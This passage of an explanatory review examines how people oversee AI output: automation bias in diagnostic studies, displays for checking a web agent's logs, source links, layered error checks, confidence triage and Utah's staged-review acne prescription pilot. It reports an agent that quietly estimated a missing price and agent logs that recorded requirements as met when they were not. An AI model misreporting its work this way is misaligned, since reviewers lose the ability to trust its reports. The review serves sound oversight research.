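The ranges in the last column separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was right from those in which it was wrong.

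Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. It helped compared with a list of five diagnoses, but not compared with a single diagnosis. Their figures imply that radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnosis in 28 of 92 readings (30.4%) with the reasoning and in 34 of 120 readings (28.3%) with only a diagnosis.

The higher overall accuracy must therefore have come from something else. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, so the radiologists had slightly better advice. They also followed correct advice a little more often. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

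The list of five did worst, perhaps because it seemed complete and discouraged radiologists from thinking of other diagnoses. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so a few especially misleading cases could have affected the comparison.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showed physicians a model's suggested diagnoses before showing them its reasoning. Twenty-eight physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They first gave their own diagnosis, answered again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and gave a third answer after seeing the model's reasoning. The suggestions improved their scores, mainly among physicians who weren't blood specialists. Adding the reasoning made no further significant difference.

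When the correct disease wasn't among the ten suggestions, physicians were much less likely to improve their diagnoses, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't change this. This doesn't necessarily mean the suggestions misled them, because a list without the right disease can't help anyone find it, and Yu and colleagues grouped unchanged answers with worse ones. Still, the reasoning gave physicians a chance to notice the model's error, but it didn't lead to better diagnoses.

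When a model makes a mistake, its explanation can be as fluent as the mistake. For example, an explanation that the patient takes 5 mg of bisoprolol for his heart would sound sensible but still give the wrong dose. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Studies can also overstate the benefit of explanations if they include only correct AI advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with a mark on the image, but all the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether marks help people reject bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

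### Displays for checking an agent's work

An AI agent that searches the web may take dozens of steps before it answers, and a reviewer has to find the one that went wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent kept a log of its actions, with screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them got the right answer.

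The researchers then tried three shorter displays. A flowchart of the agent's steps helped participants recognise 39% of wrong answers, and a written summary with links to screenshots helped them recognise 52%. A checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions did best, at 65%, but took the longest. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it makes the overall plan easy to see but hides how the agent carried out each step.

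The final study compared the original log with a version that added the checklist, highlighted the evidence and linked each requirement to the relevant step. Participants judged two right answers and two wrong answers with each display.

| Measure | Original log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
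| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that participants rejected with the original log but accepted with the other display. The reported averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display.

The green check marks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if the log was wrong. In a discharge summary, the equivalent would be a green check mark beside "medication doses checked" because the AI that wrote the summary had reported checking them.

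Participants could also use the web to redo the task themselves, and many did, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday use, so both the new display and the false confidence might matter more in practice.

### Links from each claim to its source

A link lets a reviewer go straight from a sentence to the evidence behind it. In the invented summary, clicking on "bisoprolol 5 mg" would open the medication chart, which lists 2.5 mg. Unlike an explanation, the chart doesn't come from the model that made the mistake. Links could also reduce automation bias, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to AI when its output is harder to verify.

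The most favourable test concerns data analysis. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses visits to a website. Readers can hover over a number to see the steps that produced it. For example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of shoppers in one group abandoned their purchases. Hovering over that number shows which shoppers the chatbot counted, and that 31.3% is the difference between the 67.3% who put something in their cart and the 36% who reached the checkout.

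Law and colleagues ran two online experiments, each with 90 participants, who saw claims with these links, with computer code or with no explanation. In the first, every claim was correct, and participants rated claims as more accurate with links than with no explanation. In the second, some claims were wrong, and participants rated the wrong ones as less accurate with links than with either code or no explanation. Together, the results suggest that links helped participants tell correct claims from wrong ones, since general suspicion would have lowered the ratings of correct claims too. However, lower ratings don't show that participants would correct the errors, and the claims were about online shopping figures, not clinical or academic work.

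Links were less helpful to researchers editing text. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two AI-drafted texts of about 300 words, based on four papers about exploring Mars. The researchers had ordinary links from sentences to passages for one text and used the PaperTrail tool for the other. PaperTrail splits the AI's answers into claims, matches each to a claim in the papers, and shows which claims have no support and which points from the papers are missing.

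PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the AI from 4.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of the draft as they did with ordinary links (an average of 0.75 versus 0.73, where 1 means no edits). They also found PaperTrail harder to use. More than half mentioned time pressure; they had about 20 minutes per text, and the papers were 11 to 16 pages long. One said the time limit made them depend on the AI more and check less.

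Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that a more detailed kind of link didn't change how much people edited. Both displays had links, so the study doesn't show that links are useless. The researchers also didn't count errors, so participants might have made the same number of edits but chosen better ones.

Placing each section of an AI-drafted report beside the matching chart may not save reviewers time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed reports on 24 cases in this layout. They found information easily, but their reviews took as long as before because they still had to verify the whole report.

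The usefulness of a link also depends on how the program chooses it. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes a tool for extracting data from papers. The tool compares each extracted value with the text of the source paper, shows how closely they match, and can retrieve three likely paragraphs with the shared words in bold. This should expose a value that appears nowhere in the source. As with supporting quotations, a strong match can still point to the wrong number, so the researcher has to read the paragraph.

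*GenProve* (2026), which trains models to link their sentences to sources, warns that such links can give a false sense of completeness. A discharge summary with a link for every sentence may look thoroughly checked even if it omits the patient's penicillin allergy.

### Detection, speed and confidence

The traffic light and accuracy figure have the best evidence from physicians. The links to calculations have the best evidence that people can become warier of wrong claims without becoming warier of right ones. Both remedies are promising but unproven, because neither experiment counted corrected errors. Judging first and step-by-step reasoning didn't make people better at resisting wrong answers, although diagnoses were better overall with the reasoning. CARE showed people more omissions, but the summaries they edited were no more complete. The new display for agents made reviewers faster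 and more confident, and PaperTrail made them less trusting, but neither was shown to make them better at catching errors.

Making doctors more confident without helping them catch more errors can be worse than changing nothing, because a doctor who feels sure of a wrong dose has less reason to open the chart or ask a pharmacist. A hospital that wants to compare two screens should therefore put known errors, including omissions, into realistic test drafts and count how many remain in the version the doctor signs. It should also count the correct statements she changes to wrong ones, since a screen full of warnings could increase these changes as well as real corrections.

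## How the checks combine, and which outputs a person should see

Only the errors that get past every check can harm a patient or mislead a reader. Their number depends on how many errors each check catches and whether the checks miss the same ones. It also depends on which outputs a person reads, because reviewers rarely have time to read everything closely.

### Errors that pass every check

To estimate the residual errors, start with the errors in the draft and multiply by the miss rate of each check in turn. A miss rate is 1 minus the catch rate. For every check after the first, it has to be the miss rate on errors that the earlier checks also missed:

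*Residual errors = initial errors × miss rate of check 1 × miss rate of check 2 on what check 1 missed × …*

In an invented example, an AI-drafted report has 1,000 claims, 30 of them wrong. If the checks miss errors independently, each check's catch rate doesn't depend on what the earlier checks caught. In practice, later checks will probably catch a smaller share of the errors that reach them, because earlier checks have removed the most obvious ones. The last two columns therefore assume lower catch rates.

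| Check | Catch rate when tested alone | Errors left if misses are independent | Catch rate on the errors that reach it | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 30% | 21.0 | 30% | 21.0 |
| Second-system check | 50% | 10.5 | 35% | 13.7 |
| Source check | 60% | 4.2 | 45% | 7.5 |
| Human review | 35% | 2.7 | 20% | 6.0 |

About 2.7 errors remain under the first assumption and about 6 under the second. The separate catch rates can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Twelve errors would remain if the other three checks caught only errors that the source check also caught, and possibly none if the checks mostly caught different errors.

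Models from different companies can share errors. Hossain and colleagues compared three leading models, which made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Even unrelated checks can miss the same errors if some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose 15 of the 30 errors are easy and 15 are hard, and two checks each catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each check catches 50% of the errors when tested alone. When they are used in sequence, the first leaves 15 errors, of which 13.5 are hard, so the second catches only 2.7 of those 15, or 18%.

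A hospital can avoid these assumptions by running all four checks on the same test drafts and counting the errors that remain. That count would also include errors that reviewers introduce or notice but fail to repair, which the formula ignores. If the test includes omissions, such as the missing penicillin allergy, the count can include those too.

### How false flags add up

If a check catches half of the 30 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 970 correct claims, it raises about 64 flags, 15 of which mark actual errors. A reader therefore has to look up about four claims for each error she finds.

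Using several checks raises more flags, so the reader needs a rule for which flags to follow up. The table shows an example with three automated checks, each with a false-flag rate of 5%, under the assumption that their mistakes are independent.

| Claims the reader looks up | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that any of the three checks flagged | 26 | 138 | 16% |
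| Those that at least two checks flagged | 13.5 | 7 | 66% |

Requiring two checks to agree removes nearly all the false flags, but it also misses about 12 errors that only one check found. That may be acceptable for the wording of a referral letter but not for its doses. The rule would also work less well if the systems raised the same false flags, for example because a guideline had changed since their training.

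A reader who follows up every flag and finds that five in six are false may start dismissing flags without checking them.

### How a "passed" mark affects the reader

An automated check can also mark claims as passed when it doesn't flag them. The reader may then skim those claims because she thinks an error is unlikely or that someone has already checked them. She would be partly right, since the automated checks in the example reduce the errors from 30 to between 4 and 8. But the remaining errors are likely to be harder to find, so skimming is a poor way to look for them.

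Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured something close to this effect. People using their display with green check marks were no better at recognising wrong answers but were more confident in the ones they accepted. The display also had other new features, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the marks. A direct test would give reviewers identical drafts with planted errors, put a "passed" mark on half of them, and compare reading times and catch rates.

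A check can be worth having even if its mark makes the reader less careful. Let *c* be the check's catch rate, *h* the reader's catch rate without the mark and *h′* her catch rate with it. If their misses are independent, adding the check leaves more errors only when:

*(1 − c) × (1 − h′) > 1 − h*

Suppose the reader catches 35% of errors when claims that pass a check aren't marked. With the mark, a source check that catches 60% would reduce the number of missed errors even if she caught none of the rest. A self-check that catches 30% would do harm only if her catch rate for the remaining errors fell below about 7%, but a check that catches 10% would do harm if it fell below about 28%. The greatest danger therefore comes from a weak check with a reassuring mark. A designer could reduce it by showing the flags and leaving the other claims unmarked.

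### Choosing what a person reads

A person who reads everything has a chance to catch any error, but has less attention for each claim. In the example with overlapping misses, the automated checks flag about 161 claims, 22 or 23 of them wrong. The other 839 claims contain 7.5 errors, of which human review catches 1.5. The reviewer reads about 7 flagged claims for each real error, but about 560 unflagged claims for each error she catches. Whether those 560 are worth reading depends on how much harm an error could do, as in the rule for when a check is worth doing.

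If the reader looks only at flagged claims, all 7.5 unflagged errors remain. So do errors in claims the AI system was confident about. The hospital's records would also be misleading, because they would include only errors that a check had flagged. A fall in recorded errors could mean either that the drafts had improved or that the checker had got worse.

A third approach is to match the amount of review to the consequences of an error. Sharma, Singh and Mahgoub (2026), in *Terminologia Anatomica Compliance in Generative Artificial Intelligence Outputs*, propose light checking of AI-generated anatomy material for brainstorming, moderate checking for teaching materials, and the most checking for final examinations, publications and clinical use. They describe their checklist as practical rather than validated.

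This approach misses errors in material classed as low-risk, and the use of that material can change. Sharma and colleagues cite a test in which three AI models produced 1,800 references on anatomy, of which 23.2% to 47.5% were hallucinated, depending on the model. A researcher who brainstorms with such a model may later copy a reference from the brainstorming notes into a paper. The text therefore has to be reclassified whenever someone reuses it.

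Checking a random sample prevents few errors directly. If a reviewer reads 5% of the outputs, about 95% of the errors are in outputs she never sees. But unlike the other selective approaches, a random sample lets her estimate how many errors nobody flagged, because unflagged outputs have a known chance of selection. She has to compare each selected output carefully with its source, because if she catches only 35% of the errors in the sample, her estimate will be about a third of the true figure.

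A simple random sample is much less useful for measuring a checker's catch rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 items have defects. A sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so missing one would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

Sampling flagged and unflagged claims separately lets a reviewer estimate what share of errors a checker catches. Suppose the checker flags 160 of 1,000 claims, and the reviewer examines 80 flagged and 80 unflagged ones. If she finds 12 errors in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample, she can estimate 24 errors among all 160 flagged claims and 10.5 among the 840 unflagged ones. The checker therefore caught an estimated 24 of 34.5 errors, or about 70%. The two samples need separate weights because flagged claims make up half of what she read but only 16% of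 the total. One error in 80 is compatible with anything from 1 to more than 50 errors among the 840, so the unflagged sample should be larger.

A hospital could combine these approaches by having a doctor read every dose and allergy, follow up the flags on other claims, and spend some time each week checking a random sample of the rest.

### How much confidence scores can save

Reading only the low-confidence claims works if the AI system is usually less confident when it is wrong. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested this on six kinds of document work from regulated finance. They included extracting the terms of an investment fund, checking whether a balance matched a list of transactions, and summarising a long fund document. Four models did each task three times under each of three set-ups:

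- In the plain set-up, the model simply did the task.
- In the second, it also quoted a source passage and stated its confidence for each item, and declined to answer if the document didn't support an answer.
- In the third, it did all this, then reread its output against the source and corrected it.

Ahuja calculated how much of the output a person would have to read to leave no more than 1% of items wrong. The person would start with the items with the lowest confidence and stop at a cutoff. Ahuja set the cutoff using half the cases and tested it on the other half, as a company would have to do when using a pilot to plan later work.

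| Set-up | Share a person would have to read | Combinations of model and task within the 1% limit | Average time for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-verification | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain tool required full review because it gave no confidence ratings to sort by. Citations and stated confidence roughly halved the reading. Ahuja describes self-verification as the only set-up that exceeded the error limit, but the counts in the table differ by only one combination. The self-verification cutoff also selected only 44% of the output for review, when in hindsight a person needed to read at least 47% to stay within the limit. Self-verification didn't improve accuracy either.

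No human reviewers took part. The calculation assumes that a person corrects every error in the part they read, but clinicians did far worse than that in the experiments with planted errors. At the study's average accuracy, 1,000 items from the second set-up would contain about 52 errors. To meet the limit, the cutoff would have to send at least 42 of those errors to the reviewer. If the reviewer caught only 35% of the 42, about 37 errors would remain, or 3.7% of the items. The plain tool was slightly more accurate, with about 38 errors per 1,000 items. If the reviewer read all its output and caught 35% of the errors, about 25 would remain.

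The tasks also differ from clinical work. Most of the documents were artificial and tidier than real ones, and most of the answers were exact. The task closest to writing a discharge summary was summarising real fund documents. The confidence ratings were almost useless there, scoring 0.520 where guessing scores 0.5. That test checked whether quoted passages appeared in the document, so it couldn't detect important omissions from the summary.

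A hospital that wants to use confidence scores would need to repeat the calculation with its own notes and reviewers. One good demonstration wouldn't be enough, because in Ahuja's study 57 of the 72 combinations of model, task and set-up produced at least one completely correct result, but only 32 met the stricter standards for accuracy, consistency, citations and confidence. The hospital would also have to check its answer key. One of Ahuja's keys was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake.

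### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a medical use of AI in which human review decreases in stages. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments to adults without a doctor writing the prescription. Patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the app chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app doesn't treat severe acne.

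The pilot is a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement that suspends some rules for a limited test. Bignami and colleagues recommend sandboxes for clinical AI, with mandatory human oversight as one of the safeguards. In Utah, the oversight has three stages:

| Patients | Who issues the prescription | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | The app, after a physician approves it | Every prescription, before it goes out |
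| Next 400 | The app | Every prescription, afterwards |
| After the 500th | The app | A sample of at least 10%, afterwards |

Accounts differ on how often physicians will review the final sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports weekly reviews, while HealthDay reports monthly ones.

To move to the next stage, the app's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, according to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The app must also miss no "hard stops", which are cases where it should refer the patient to a physician because the drug isn't suitable for them.

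Each prescription carries a clinician's name even if no clinician saw it before it went out. The company, Nolla, also remains responsible. Its contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), prohibits terms of service that disclaim liability for harm from the app's outputs.

Reviews in the later stages measure the app's performance, but they come too late to stop a prescription from going out. The same state office has since drafted a law that would make this distinction explicit. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that, under the draft of 24 November, a "meaningful review" happens before the output reaches the patient and concerns that patient, so reviews of prescriptions that have already gone out would not qualify.

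### What the reviews in Utah can detect

If a share *p* of prescriptions have a serious error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% shows that reviewers who find no serious errors in *n* prescriptions can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. That limit is 3% for the first 100 patients and 0.6% for the first 500.

The table shows how often reviewers would see no serious errors, assuming one prescription per patient and reviewers who recognise every error. The last column uses an invented volume of 200 prescriptions a week, of which physicians review 10%.

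| True rate of serious errors | None in the first 100 | None in the first 500 | None in a weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost never | 54% |
| 1% | 37% | 1% | 82% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 37% | 96% |
| 0.05% | 95% | 78% | 99% |

The first 500 reviews can reveal an error that affects 1 patient in 100, but would probably miss one that affects 1 in 2,000.

The final stage is much weaker because each faulty prescription has only a 1 in 10 chance of being in the sample. The app would have to issue 29 faulty prescriptions before there was a 95% chance that a physician had reviewed at least one of them. At an error rate of 0.2%, that would take about 14,500 prescriptions. If physicians recognised only half the faulty prescriptions they reviewed, the app would have to issue 59 faulty ones before there was a 95% chance that a physician had recognised at least one.

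Patients may reveal some problems sooner. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. But a patient whose cream doesn't work may not report it. The light review is easier to justify for these treatments than for most drugs, since their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

The condition of 95% agreement is also less demanding than it seems. If the app's true rate of agreement with physicians were 92%, it would still reach 95% in about 18% of samples of 100. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's claim that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases. But agreement doesn't show that a prescription is right, especially if the physician sees the app's choice before making her own.

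Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the app is wrong either. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Slides for the state's medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that physicians agreed with that system as often as they agreed with each other. The evidence comes from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the state has begun an independent review. To interpret Nolla's 95%, the state would need to know how often two physicians independently choose the same acne treatment.

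Doctronic's pilot has larger review stages than Nolla's but may provide less evidence about any one drug, because it covers many more. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a system that can renew 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If each patient renewed one drug and the drugs were equally common, reviewers would see six or seven cases of each. Nolla's first 500 patients would provide about 62 cases for each of its eight treatments.

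The hard-stop condition has a similar problem. It requires zero misses, which is weak evidence if the app should have stopped only a few patients. Suppose 5 of the first 100 patients have a reason for exclusion, such as pregnancy, and the app stops all five. An app that misses 45% of such patients would still have a 5% chance of doing this. Even if the app stopped all 25 such patients among the first 500, a miss rate of 11% would remain plausible.

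Nolla could test this without waiting for more patients by giving the app 300 realistic cases that it should refer to a physician, covering every reason for exclusion. If it referred all 300, the state could be 95% confident that the app would miss fewer than 1% of similar cases.
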